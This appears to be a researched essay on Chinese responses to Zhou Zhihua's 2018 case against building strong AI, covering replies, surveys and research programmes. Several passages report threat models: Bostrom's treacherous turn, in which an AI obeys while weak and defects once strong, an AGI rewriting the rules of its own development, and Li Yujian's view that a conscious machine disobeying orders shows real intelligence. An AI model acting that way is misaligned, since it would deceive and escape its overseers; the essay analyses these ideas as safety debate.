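# Chinese responses to Zhou Zhihua's case against pursuing strong AI

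## What Zhou Zhihua argued in 2018

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in his essay 关于强人工智能 ("On Strong AI") that researchers should not pursue strong AI. The essay appeared in *Communications of the CCF*, the monthly magazine of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computer scientists. Strong AI (强人工智能) means a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a human's. In Chinese debate the term often also implies that the machine would be conscious or have a will of its own. Weak AI (弱人工智能) covers systems that recognise faces, translate sentences or play Go without being said to have minds.

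Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published a reply. But most Chinese authors who write about strong AI never mention Zhou. They reached similar or opposite views independently, some of them years before his essay, so reading them as his allies or opponents would be a mistake. Zhou's argument matters beyond one magazine because several Chinese research programmes aim at general AI (通用人工智能, or AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. General AI may or may not be what Zhou warned against.

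### Zhou, the magazine and the years around AlphaGo

Zhou is one of the most central figures in Chinese machine learning. He made his name in ensemble learning, a family of methods that combine the predictions of many models into a better one, and he wrote a Chinese textbook on machine learning. In 2018, the year of the essay, he led the founding of Nanjing University's AI school, the first in the country according to the South China Morning Post's *Scientist from Nanjing University takes up top role at international AI organisation* (2023). He was also the first person teaching at a mainland Chinese institution to become president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, the role in that headline. His team runs a joint laboratory with Huawei that has turned more than ten research results into products. This record doesn't make his argument right, but his call for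 colleagues to stay away from strong AI can't be dismissed as an outsider's view, because he builds AI and trains others to do it.

Zhou's readers were also professionals who could act on his advice, because *Communications of the CCF* is a magazine for people who work in computing.

Zhou's essay followed several years of excitement about AI. In May 2017 AlphaGo, the Go program of the London company DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to none, and in July the State Council issued a national plan for AI. At a round table that Wenhui Bao (文汇报) published as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017), the humanities scholar Yu Hai said the defeat had made many people worry about human dignity. He called it one of a series of blows to human pride that began with Copernicus, but added that what AI could do was still quite limited. An article in People's Forum (人民论坛), *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界*, also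 published before Zhou's essay, was even more reserved. It classed AlphaGo as weak AI, a tool that "learns" only metaphorically, and argued that such a tool might well pass the Turing test (fooling a human judge in conversation) without having intentions or felt experience.

The CCF's magazine had already taken a position of sorts in June 2015, when it ran *奇点理论* (2015), a column by William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Its full title is a question about whether "singularity theory" is a scientific theory about AI or junk science. Wang was provoked by a blog post by the American writer Tim Urban, which had spread on WeChat in translation that February and compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an almighty god on Earth. Urban drew on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans will merge with machines in 2045.

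Wang argued that the theory did not meet a US National Academy of Sciences definition of a scientific theory, because it had no mathematical statement, no testable measure and no repeatable experiment behind it. He wrote that mainstream AI research had never accepted it and that nobody in the field was working on it. He saw no need at all for people to worry about their safety, since speech recognisers still failed on children, old people and strong accents, and deep learning had produced no breakthrough in reasoning or planning. A good part of the column attacks Kurzweil personally, which adds little, and its list of what machines could not do is now badly out of date. Wang's observation about the profession is relevant to Zhou, who built on the same observation two and a half years later but drew a different conclusion.

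### The steps of the argument

Zhou's essay, better known in outline than in wording, begins by distinguishing weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI is the effort to build tools that behave intelligently, while strong AI is the effort to build a machine with a mind of its own and intelligence at or above the human level. Zhou holds that mainstream research has aimed at weak AI and that the field's successes have come from it. He concludes that improving weak AI will not by itself produce strong AI, and says nobody knows a technique that would. Finally, he argues separately that researchers should not attempt strong AI even if it were possible, because a machine with its own intentions could turn against the people who made it.

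Zhou's own words on whether to pursue strong AI are easiest to check in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao 2022), a panel discussion from four years later, edited for *National Science Review*. The chair, the computer scientist Lin Huimin, asked whether AI needs consciousness and emotion. Zhou answered that computer scientists want to make tools that obey and help people, and he saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that "may disobey or even take the place of human beings". He later complained that the public does not understand this and feels threatened by a project that most AI researchers are not pursuing.

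"No need" is milder than "should not", because unnecessary research can still be harmless, and a researcher who is merely curious about machine consciousness could ignore the remark. But Zhou mentioned the danger in the same sentence, so the difference is probably one of tone and occasion. He was talking to neuroscientists and psychologists on a friendly panel and was not trying to stop anyone.

On the panel, Zhou also compared AI with flight. Birds inspired people to build aircraft, but aircraft fly by different mechanisms, and nobody demands that they fly as birds do. One proposed road to strong AI is brain-inspired AI (类脑智能), which tries to reach intelligence by copying the structure or workings of the brain. Zhou doubts that copying works. He cites attempts to reproduce the timed electrical spikes of real neurons, which after half a century had yielded very limited success in algorithms.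 Deep learning, he said, broke through thanks to a computational trick, training a many-layered network one layer at a time and then refining the whole. He grants that a model of the neuron from 1943 still underlies almost all deep networks. He thinks neuroscience can suggest what to try, but that working out how to do it takes mathematics and engineering.

The failure of brain-copying is decent evidence that this approach is slow, but weaker evidence that no approach can work. The comparison with flight even counts against the broader conclusion, since aircraft fly without feathers. If intelligence resembles flight, engineers might reach a human level of it by methods that owe little to the brain, and the failure of brain-copying would then be no evidence of whether strong AI is near.

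### Two claims that come apart

Zhou argued that there is no path to strong AI and that people should not look for one. The first claim is factual and the second is moral, and neither depends on the other.

Zhou's factual claim has two parts, and the first is stronger than the second. The first, that mainstream research has not aimed at strong AI, describes what researchers have been trying to do, and Wang had said much the same in 2015. The second, that their work will never lead to strong AI, does not follow from the first, because fields sometimes find things they were not looking for. Zhou therefore needs the further premise that building tools cannot produce a mind as a by-product, and the disagreement is over that premise.

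Bin Liu (2021), in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, defends that premise. Liu, a researcher at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, does not cite Zhou, so his paper is an independent argument for a similar view. He thinks people disagree about AI's progress because they confuse weak AI, which has advanced enormously, with strong AI, which has hardly advanced. Like Zhou, he draws a comparison with birds, saying that flying machines are unlikely to develop into birds and do not need to. His more formal reason is that the field has no test for strong AI, since a machine could pass the Turing test without understanding anything, and he thinks this lack holds strong AI back. The lack of a test could well cause confusion over whether a given machine qualifies, but it is a poor reason to expect that none will, because strong AI could exist before anyone has a test for it.

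A person can accept or reject the factual and moral claims separately. Kurzweil, as Wang presents him, rejects both, since he thinks the machine is coming and welcomes it. Wang himself accepted something close to the factual claim, concluded that there was nothing to fear, and saw no need for a moral rule. Someone else might agree with Zhou that no path exists today but want to find one because understanding the mind is very valuable. Someone who thinks the path is short has the most urgent reason to accept the moral claim. Zeng and Sun (2023) asked about "can" and "should" separately when they surveyed opinion in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*.

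On the 2022 panel, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came closest to agreeing with both of Zhou's claims. According to Zhao's record, he said that an AI agent reproducing human intelligence as a whole is neither possible nor necessary, and that the field should not make it a major research direction. Tan was agreeing with what Zhou had just said, and he did not mention the essay.

Others on the panel disagreed. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan argued that an AI meant to live and work with people as a counterpart would seem to need self-consciousness, since it would have to recognise emotions and respond to them suitably. Zhou replied that programs can already exhibit emotion, though no one can say that they have it. This is a fair answer if coexistence requires only good behaviour. The neuroscientist Gu Yong's objection is harder to answer. He said that consciousness is ill defined,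 but that some better-defined parts of it are probably useful to tools. A self-driving car should be able to infer the intentions of other vehicles. A robot arm learns new tasks faster if it has a model of its own body, and he cited one that learned such a model by moving at random and could then pick up balls and drop them in a cup. If Gu is right, people who want only good tools will have ordinary engineering reasons to build parts of what Zhou wants left alone, and it is unclear at what point they would have to stop.

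That question is awkward for Zhou because he also told the panel that it is hard to judge whether machines really have intelligence, and that computer scientists do not much care. A ban on making conscious machines is hard to obey if nobody can tell when a machine is conscious. The natural fix is to base the ban on behaviour instead, and prohibit machines that pursue their own aims against human instructions. Researchers could follow that rule, and it would still address what frightened Zhou. But it may cover more than he wanted, since it would also prohibit machines that behave this way without any inner life.

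### The dilemma for researchers

Zhou urged his colleagues not to pursue strong AI, arguing that the work is pointless if they expect to fail and dangerous if they expect to succeed.

The obvious complaint is that real researchers expect neither. They think success is possible, perhaps unlikely, and carry on. A little arithmetic shows that this does not get them out. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds, *b* the worth of what it yields if it fails, and *d* the net harm if it succeeds. The expected worth of the project is then

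(1 − *p*)*b* − *pd*.

Zhou's claim that failed work is worthless sets *b* to zero, and his claim that success is dangerous makes *d* positive. That leaves −*pd*, which is never above zero, whatever the probability of success. Anyone who rejects the dilemma therefore has to dispute one of those two values.

To begin with *b*, failed attempts at large goals often leave something useful behind. Zhou's own example of the 1943 neuron model shows how much engineers can gain from the study of the brain, even if they have no interest in building one. Liu counts research as part of the strong-AI paradigm if it offers any new clue to how human intelligence arises or how a machine could implement it, which includes some early work on neural networks. Such research is not idle, even if it never leads to a thinking machine. Zhou could answer that he objects only to attempts to build strong AI, not to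 brain science, but that would narrow his target considerably.

If *b* is above zero, the project is worth doing as long as *p* is smaller than *b*/(*b* + *d*). If the harm of success, *d*, is a thousand times the worth of the by-products, *b*, the work is justified only if the chance of success is below about one in a thousand. If the harm is the displacement of humanity, that chance must be close to zero. This creates a tension between Zhou's factual and moral claims, because the stronger his case that no path exists, the smaller *p* becomes and the weaker the moral objection to trying.

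The value of *d* is also disputable. It is large if a strong AI would have a will of its own and people could not control it, and the picture of a disobedient organism assumes both. Someone who thinks designers could shape the machine's aims will put the harm lower. Someone who expects a rival laboratory to build strong AI anyway will say that abstaining prevents nothing, and may even conclude that careful people ought to build it first. Zhou's best reply is that he was writing to a profession, and abstaining would prevent the harm if the whole field did it, though not if only one laboratory did. But the dilemma is framed in terms of each researcher's private expectations, and it includes no way to get the whole field to abstain.

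### What "strong AI" refers to

Much depends on what kind of machine is meant, and the Chinese terms do not settle this. The terms "strong" and "weak" come from the American philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 thought experiment Liu retells. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese notes passed under the door. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of the notes. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are powerful tools for studying minds. His distinction does not concern level of ability, so a machine could be strong in his sense without being very capable.

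Chinese authors have since used "strong AI" in other senses. In 2015, Wang defined it by level of intelligence, saying that machines reach strong AI when their IQ passes that of humans. Liu keeps Searle's idea of real intelligence but gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for it. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), by Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎), Zhang Yuhuai (张玉槐) and colleagues, also treats the terms as equivalent. Its abstract has "AGI" in brackets after 强人工智能, and its English title uses "Artificial General Intelligence" where the Chinese has "strong AI". Huang Tiejun, who had replied to Zhou, is a co-author.

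Yet general AI can also mean something much plainer. At a conference in Beijing in May 2017, half a year before Zhou's essay, Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked a panel that included Huang whether deep learning was the final solution to general AI or whether the field should look for another way. The events site Huodongjia (活动家) published the transcript as *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). Shan was asking about technical routes, and one can debate that question without supposing that the resulting machine would want anything. Tan made the distinction himself in Zhao's panel, saying that using one AI system for many tasks is good but that he rejects the wholesale reproduction of human intelligence.

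A researcher who defends general AI in Shan's sense may therefore agree with Zhou that nobody should build a machine with a will of its own, while working on one that can do most things. The two positions are compatible only if broad ability does not produce a will. Zhou's factual claim that tools do not grow into minds by themselves implies that it does not. A defender of general AI who rejects that claim can no longer rely on the distinction between broad ability and a will, and has to answer his moral objection.

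## Published replies from researchers, philosophers and the press

Huang Tiejun replied a month after Zhou's essay, in the February 2018 issue of the same magazine, with 也谈强人工智能 ("Also on Strong AI"). Chinese authors often use 也谈, "also discussing", to show that they are joining an argument someone else began. The connection is clearer in the English titles. Liu Yuqing and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI that Huang co-authored, list Zhou's essay as "Views on artificial general intelligence" and Huang's as "Different views on artificial general intelligence". Each piece is two pages long.

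The text of Huang's reply is hard to find, and it is unconfirmed whether he names Zhou in it. His argument is available only as a one-clause summary in the 2021 paper. According to that clause, people must not confine themselves to weak AI, nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence, and ultimate scientific questions such as the mystery of consciousness still need an answer. Huang helped write the paper, so the summary is probably fair to him, but it leaves out the reasons for his conclusions.

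All three points bear mainly on Zhou's moral claim, and nothing in the clause addresses the danger. The appeal to unsolved science is the best of them, because it gives the research value even if nobody succeeds in building the machine, and Zhou's dilemma holds only if failed attempts are worthless. The appeal to inevitability is weaker than it seems. If nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence, Zhou's call to his colleagues is futile, but a researcher who believes this could just as well spend a career preparing for the machine as building it. The appeal also depends on there being a path to strong AI, which Zhou denies.

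Liu and colleagues also give Zhou one clause in their 2021 paper. They report his view that recent progress came from weak AI, that mainstream scholars have not made AGI their aim, and that worry about AGI is a reason not to recommend actively pursuing it. This is milder than his dilemma and omits his claim that nobody knows a technique for building strong AI. They cite Zhou and Huang, without disputing either, alongside Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who thinks real AI is still remote, and the mathematician Xu Zongben, who expects decades of work on what he considers a mathematical problem. They then turn to safeguards.

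### Whether copying the brain would work

Huang thought strong AI possible well before Zhou wrote. In January 2015 the newspaper China Reading Weekly (中华读书报) published his article on whether people can make a "superbrain". The article appeared three years before Zhou's, so it isn't a reply, but it sets out the case Huang brought to the exchange.

The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises that case. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the human brain in hardware or in simulation. Given exponential progress in technology, he thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. In his view, machines would have better components than brains and could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves repeatedly. He hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and would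 carry people past their physical limits. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

Huang's article contradicted Zhou's factual claim before Zhou made it. Huang also partly accepted the premise of Zhou's moral claim, since he did not know whether the machine would be good or bad for people. He still wanted to go ahead.

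In 2021 he still saw the brain as the route to AGI. Liu and colleagues expect researchers to analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail over the following twenty years, and they expect a brain-like machine (类脑机) built from that knowledge to become the physical platform for AGI. They agree with Zhou that improving the algorithms of weak AI, the route most of the field was taking, cannot by itself produce AGI, though they cite a 2019 article in a philosophy journal for this point rather than Zhou. The factual disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, and concerns whether copying the brain supplies the technique that Zhou says nobody has.

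On the 2022 *National Science Review* panel, Zhou complained about the poor record of attempts to copy the way neurons spike. The complaint was not addressed to Huang and only partly answers Huang's proposal. Those attempts borrowed one feature of neurons, so their failure is weak evidence against Huang's plan to reproduce the brain's structure in detail. But Huang has only a forecast to set against Zhou's complaint. According to the 2021 paper, fulfilling that forecast would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and then simulating it, with high-throughput microscopes and supercomputers.

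Both men's arguments assumed that ordinary machine learning was unlikely to reach strong AI first. Large neural networks trained on broad data, known in Chinese as 大模型 ("large models"), later cast doubt on that assumption.

### How the 2021 paper treats the danger

Liu and colleagues first define AGI as one system that handles every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each. They then add consciousness, values, a worldview and possibly the instincts of a living thing, and they speak of machines "with souls". Because this is the machine Zhou warned against, they cannot reply to him, as other defenders of general AI can, that a machine of broad ability need not have a will.

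The authors trace the risk to three sources. The first is that nobody can see inside the models. They imagine a brain-like machine that diagnoses patients. Doctors could judge its reliability only by statistics, because they could not tell which facts about a patient had led to the diagnosis. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. Their example is a European rocket lost because a number was too precise for the hardware that received it. The third is autonomous consciousness, on which they go further than Zhou. They say people would control the first version of the system, but it could write the rules of its own later development and pass beyond human understanding.

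They also explain why testing might not catch the problem. They borrow the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折) from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, meaning the point at which an AI that obeyed while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop obeying. They compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, like an owner and a hired manager, except that this agent can devise strategies of its own. Good behaviour in early tests would then not show that an AI will be reliable later. They conclude that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, disaster is the default outcome, which is a stronger claim than Zhou's remark that such machines "may disobey".

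The paper proposes many remedies, but they are not very convincing. For the research stage, it recommends interpretable models, common standards for training and data, explicit limits on each action, and monitors that interrupt any action that breaks those limits. For the application stage, it recommends that designers choose the machine's motives and load human values into it. The paper openly acknowledges the difficulties. Asimov's laws of robotics leave "harm" and "human" undefined. A machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles. If designers start with a well-motivated agent and make it more intelligent, its motives may not survive the change.

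The paper's proposal on values nearly undermines itself. The authors suggest that evolutionary algorithms could instil human values, then observe that those values came from a very long biological evolution and that the mechanism could be reproduced only in a whole-brain emulation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* fairly describes the passage as closer to "a ramble of some related thoughts" than to a research proposal. It also points out a worse problem: the paper lists consciousness as a source of uncontrollable risk, yet recommends meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly so that AGI can develop autonomous consciousness as humans do. The authors may mean two different things by the word, and in the second case only the capacity to learn quickly from few examples. If they mean the same thing both times, they are recommending the development of something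 they list as a risk.

In reply to Zhou's moral claim, Liu and colleagues accept that AGI is dangerous but rely on being able to control it. Their main reason for pursuing it anyway is that people want it and are already building it. This doesn't show that anyone should help build it, though it is a reason to work on safety. Liu and colleagues complain, with some justice, that Chinese universities and companies give safety little attention.

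### Philosophers and historians who share the fear

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also wrote an essay about superintelligence in 2018. Ding introduced an English translation of it in *The Bostrom of China?*. In summarizing the essay, Ding doesn't mention Zhou or present it as a reply to anyone. It is not established whether Zhao cites Zhou, so the essay is best treated as independent of Zhou's argument.

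Zhao separates near-term worries, such as unemployment, AI weapons and people's estrangement from one another, from the long-term risk that a superintelligence poses to human existence. He asks for baseline safety conditions to address the long-term risk. People would need practically boundless energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that they and the machine had no reason to compete for it. Engineers would build in a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to rewrite its own program. The world would also need a new politics, which he bases on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven" (天下).

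Zhao shares Zhou's fear, but according to Ding he sets conditions for living with superintelligence rather than asking researchers to abstain. The first condition removes only one motive for conflict. The second works only if a machine cleverer than its makers does not find a way around it. The third is utopian, but it addresses how to get everybody to act together, a problem that Zhou's appeal to individual researchers leaves unsolved.

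Wang Yanyu, a historian of technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closer to Zhou's moral claim, though without naming Zhou. *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research", 2020) argues for a separate field devoted to the risks of AI. Wang distinguishes two kinds of strong AI. The first one day becomes conscious and sets out to control humanity. Wang considers this kind unrealisable, and more a philosophical idea than a scientific one. The second can change its goals or form new ones and act on them. Wang thinks this kind will very probably arrive, given enough time.

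The distinction is useful to anyone who wants to base a ban on behaviour rather than consciousness, because people can at least look for goals that a machine's designers did not give it. Wang's evidence that such machines are coming is uneven. Google's AutoML, a 2017 system that designs other AI systems, does show machines taking over part of the design work. Wang also says that a robot called Promobot IR77 tried to escape from its laboratory twice within a week in 2016, but this shows very little, because a robot can move towards a door without having formed a goal of its own.

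Wang wants red lines around certain directions of research, enforced by warnings, the withdrawal of funding and, for serious harm, prosecution. They are meant to counter the belief that science has no forbidden zones, which Wang thinks helps drive researchers towards the second kind of strong AI. Wang considers ethical codes inadequate because they exhort but do not punish. One of the article's examples weakens any appeal to professional conscience, including Zhou's. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at an international AI conference. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed opening formal negotiations on such weapons.

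Wang also draws on Liu Yidong (刘益东), who coined the term 致毁知识, roughly "knowledge that brings ruin", in 1999. Liu Yidong argues that AI could threaten people before it surpasses them overall, and that ethics fails because it cannot bind every expert. The idea that some research is too dangerous to do had therefore appeared in Chinese publications long before Zhou applied it to strong AI.

### Agreement on the facts without the moral

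Bin Liu's 2021 paper, which does not cite Zhou, makes only the factual claim. Liu treats strong AI as a scientific problem and does not argue that it would be wrong to build.

Liu's title says weak AI is "likely to never" become strong, but at the end he claims this only for the "foreseeable future". His account of deep learning also gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. He thinks its great lesson is that training on enough data can reveal unexpected shortcuts through extremely hard problems, as when AlphaGo won without having to understand the strategies that human players had developed over millennia. Predictions of "never" are unreliable in a field that keeps finding such shortcuts. Liu can reply that a shortcut produces performance and not understanding, and that GPT-3, the language model he cites, writes fluently without understanding anything. But then his claim shouldn't reassure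 someone afraid of what machines might do, since a machine without understanding in his sense could still do great harm.

In *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, Li Yujian (2024) of Guilin University of Electronic Technology accepts much of Zhou's picture of strong AI but wants to build such a machine. He presents his theory as the continuation of an essay he published in 2005, not as a contribution to the 2018 exchange. He treats consciousness, rather than ability, as the mark of strong AI, so he would include a conscious machine with the intelligence of a bee but excludes ChatGPT. He grants that a conscious machine might follow its own choices and disobey human orders, but he counts this in its favour, as the mark of real intelligence.

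Against the claim that nobody knows a technique, Li proposes a physical condition for consciousness. A stimulus *X* reaches a sensor, which turns it into a signal *Y*, and a part of that signal, *Y*₃, goes on to produce awareness. Awareness arises, he argues, when the subject holds on to *Y*₃, ready to link it to memory, action or language, and cannot tell it apart from *X*. He derives a limit on what the subject can be aware of:

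I(*X*; *Y*₃) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *C*.

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and *C* is the most information the sensor can take in. The inequality is correct, but it holds for any chain in which each signal depends only on the one before, including a camera that feeds a hard disk. It limits awareness without showing how a machine could become aware. The condition does not explain this either, because only something that already has a point of view can mistake a signal for the world. The proposal therefore does not refute Zhou's claim that nobody knows how to build strong AI.

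### What reached the wider public

It is unclear how widely Chinese technology media and forums reprinted Zhou's essay, ran headlines about it or carried readers' comments on it. Headlines from the years before it give an idea of how the subject was presented. Tim Urban's post on superintelligence spread on WeChat under a Chinese title that announced AI had reached the singularity and promised the "strongest" argument for it, according to William Wang's column. When researchers including Huang discussed in 2017 whether deep learning leads to general AI, the events site 活动家 billed the session as a war of words. Zhou's advice against pursuing strong AI would have been hard to present in that style, though an editor could easily have turned his fear of disobedient machines into a headline.

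Published replies also tend to come from people with a reason to write them. Huang, who had argued for brain-like machines for years, had a strong reason to answer Zhou in print, but researchers who simply agreed with the essay did not need to publish anything. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to speak where the leadership has not settled on a view, but that some may comment on AI safety partly to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists.

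## What surveys and research programmes show

Most people who work on AI in China have never published a view on strong AI. In 2021, Yi Zeng and Kang Sun surveyed about 300 of them, along with some 700 people from other fields, asking questions such as "Do you think Strong AI can be achieved?" and "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?" Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun works.

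Zeng and Sun defined general AI as AI that adapts to its surroundings and can do everything a human can, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every respect. They used "strong AI" to cover both. Neither definition includes consciousness or a will, so a respondent could favour strong AI in this sense and still share Zhou's objection.

### Who answered, and what they thought

The survey ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. The researchers shared a link to its 13 questions through their own WeChat contacts, and anyone with the link could respond. They also recruited 63 holders of academic honours through four organisations, including the China Computer Federation, whose magazine had published Zhou's essay, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose dean, Huang Tiejun, helped with the outreach. Zeng and Sun received 1,049 replies and discarded 17. Of the remaining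 1,032 respondents, 14% were AI scholars, 15% developed AI technology, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% worked in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations.

More than 76% of the AI professionals thought strong AI was achievable, and the other groups differed little from them. Across the whole sample, 77% thought people should develop it. Support was lowest among scholars of the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, and higher among AI professionals and natural scientists. But the percentages imply that only 35 of 55 humanities and social science scholars said yes, and even a random sample of 55 would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

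The survey's most relevant finding for Zhou's argument is the overlap between two answers. Besides the 77% who favoured development, 68% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views, accepting the danger but not the duty to abstain that Zhou derived from it. Someone who thinks the risk is small and the benefits are large can consistently hold both, but Zeng and Sun did not ask how large people thought the risk was.

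Few respondents expected strong AI soon. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Only about 5% of the honoured experts thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly. AI professionals and natural scientists were keener than scholars of the humanities on building strong AI, but were also more likely to say it would never arrive.

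Zeng and Sun infer that Chinese respondents expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad do. They note that 89% of their sample chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, whereas 90% of the AI scholars surveyed by the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected it by about 2109. The comparison doesn't work, because "after 2120" has no end, so the 89% includes everyone who gave any date at all. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites contrary evidence from an international survey of people who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 28 years among the Chinese respondents and 76 among the Americans.

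Zeng and Sun drew their volunteers largely from their own networks, so their survey cannot show what share of Chinese AI researchers, let alone the public, wants strong AI. People who find the subject exciting are also more likely to respond. The honoured experts, 79% of whom favoured development, came partly through an academy whose dean had long argued for building a superbrain. Zeng and Sun did not test Zhou's reasoning on their respondents. They mention "some scholars and social figures" who say that strong AI is dangerous and should not be developed, but they do not name him. They add that preventing its development would go against the majority view, which is true of their respondents but does not address the danger.

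### A citation that reverses the result

A later article, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), reports nearly the opposite finding. Written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, it states that "most experts hold negative attitudes towards LLM [large language model] development". Fu credits the finding to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and cites "CLAI Research, March 12, 2023". CLAI is Zeng's centre, and the date matches that of the strong-AI survey.

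That survey did not ask about language models. Most respondents viewed strong AI favourably, the experts slightly more so than the rest. Fu may have mistaken the widespread worry about existential risk for hostility to the technology, but this is a guess. A footnote in the article warns that the data predate China's first AI chatbot and that some experts may have changed their minds. That warning is reasonable for answers collected in 2021, but it does not correct the claim.

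Zeng, Sun and two colleagues did ask about large models a few weeks after that date, following an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) covers 566 people who had answered by 4 April. Of the respondents, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society. They split almost evenly on the pause: 27% supported it, another 6% wanted to halt all large-model research for six months, 31% were opposed and 30% thought a pause would not work. Yet 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Among people who worked on such models, 46% opposed the pause and 81% supported the framework.

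The second survey's respondents were also volunteers, so it cannot establish what most experts believe either. But it covered the right subject, and its result contradicts Fu's sentence. Fu also had a later survey available, Corvino and Li (2024), which the foundation itself had published in *Survey*. Of the 1,028 students polled at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Students are not experts, but their answers don't support Fu's sentence. The views of the named critics of large models whom Fu quotes don't depend on the survey.

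### The 2017 plan and Tan Tieniu's lecture

Research funding is stronger evidence of an institution's aims than survey answers are. China's central government had taken an interest in general AI before Zhou wrote. In July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) quotes a phrase from the plan about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能 (general AI). The Chinese phrase he quotes contains that term, so both statements cannot be right.

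According to *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises American policymakers, the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI. But the words Johnson quotes only set a topic for mathematical research and do not promise any particular kind of machine.

The plan has much more on the brain. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, by the CSET analysts Hannas and Chang, counts 27 uses of "brain" in the plan and about 20 of "brain-inspired". Two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory concern the brain. One would combine human and machine intelligence, and the other would reproduce brain-like perception, learning and memory. Zhou later expressed doubts about copying the brain, so the state was backing work that he considers unpromising. But brain-like chips can also go into ordinary tools.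 The plan also came out six months before his essay, so its drafters cannot have been rejecting it.

In the autumn of 2018, after Zhou's essay appeared, Tan Tieniu lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan is a computer-vision researcher and was then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, treats "general AI" and "strong AI" as the same thing and calls the move towards it an "inevitable trend". He describes all-round human-level intelligence as the field's "grand ultimate goal". He was surveying AI for legislators and did not frame the lecture as a reply to Zhou.

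The lecture also contained many cautions. Tan said that general AI was still at its starting stage, that machines had "IQ, but not EQ", and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps. He wanted goals set in stages to suit the technology of the day. He called the belief that robots will enslave people within 30 years a popular misconception, though he mentioned loss of control over security as a possible harm. His main worry was wasted effort, which puts him nearer to Zhou's factual claim than to the moral one. Hannas and colleagues use his "inevitable trend" line as evidence that China's research establishment welcomes general AI. The line is fair evidence, but it sounds more eager without his warnings.

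On the 2022 panel, Tan dismissed the idea of reproducing human intelligence as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with this "grand ultimate goal". He may have changed his mind, or in 2018 he may have meant a machine that matches what people can do without working the way they do.

### BAAI and BIGAI

Of all the Chinese institutions with such aims, BAAI goes against Zhou's advice most directly. It was founded in Beijing in 2018, the year of his essay, to bring together neuroscience, cognitive science and information science. According to Hannas and colleagues, the purpose was to build "strong artificial intelligence" (强人工智能), the term in Zhou's title, and "super-brain" systems. Its leader, Huang, had answered Zhou in print, so at least one person in charge very probably knew the argument and went ahead anyway. The officials who supported the academy may not have known it.

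BAAI built platforms for simulating biological intelligence. It also produced Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, and described it as a step towards general AI. A group at BAAI led by Zeng drew up the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines.

Zeng made an argument that bears on Zhou's moral claim, though he was discussing AI guidelines, not answering Zhou. In a 2019 newspaper article that Hannas and Chang quote, he observed that narrow AI is risky too, because it will meet situations its designers did not foresee. Some general ability might make it more robust. This is a good reason not to assume that weak AI is safe. It supports making a tool more flexible, but a tool can become much more flexible without reaching the human level.

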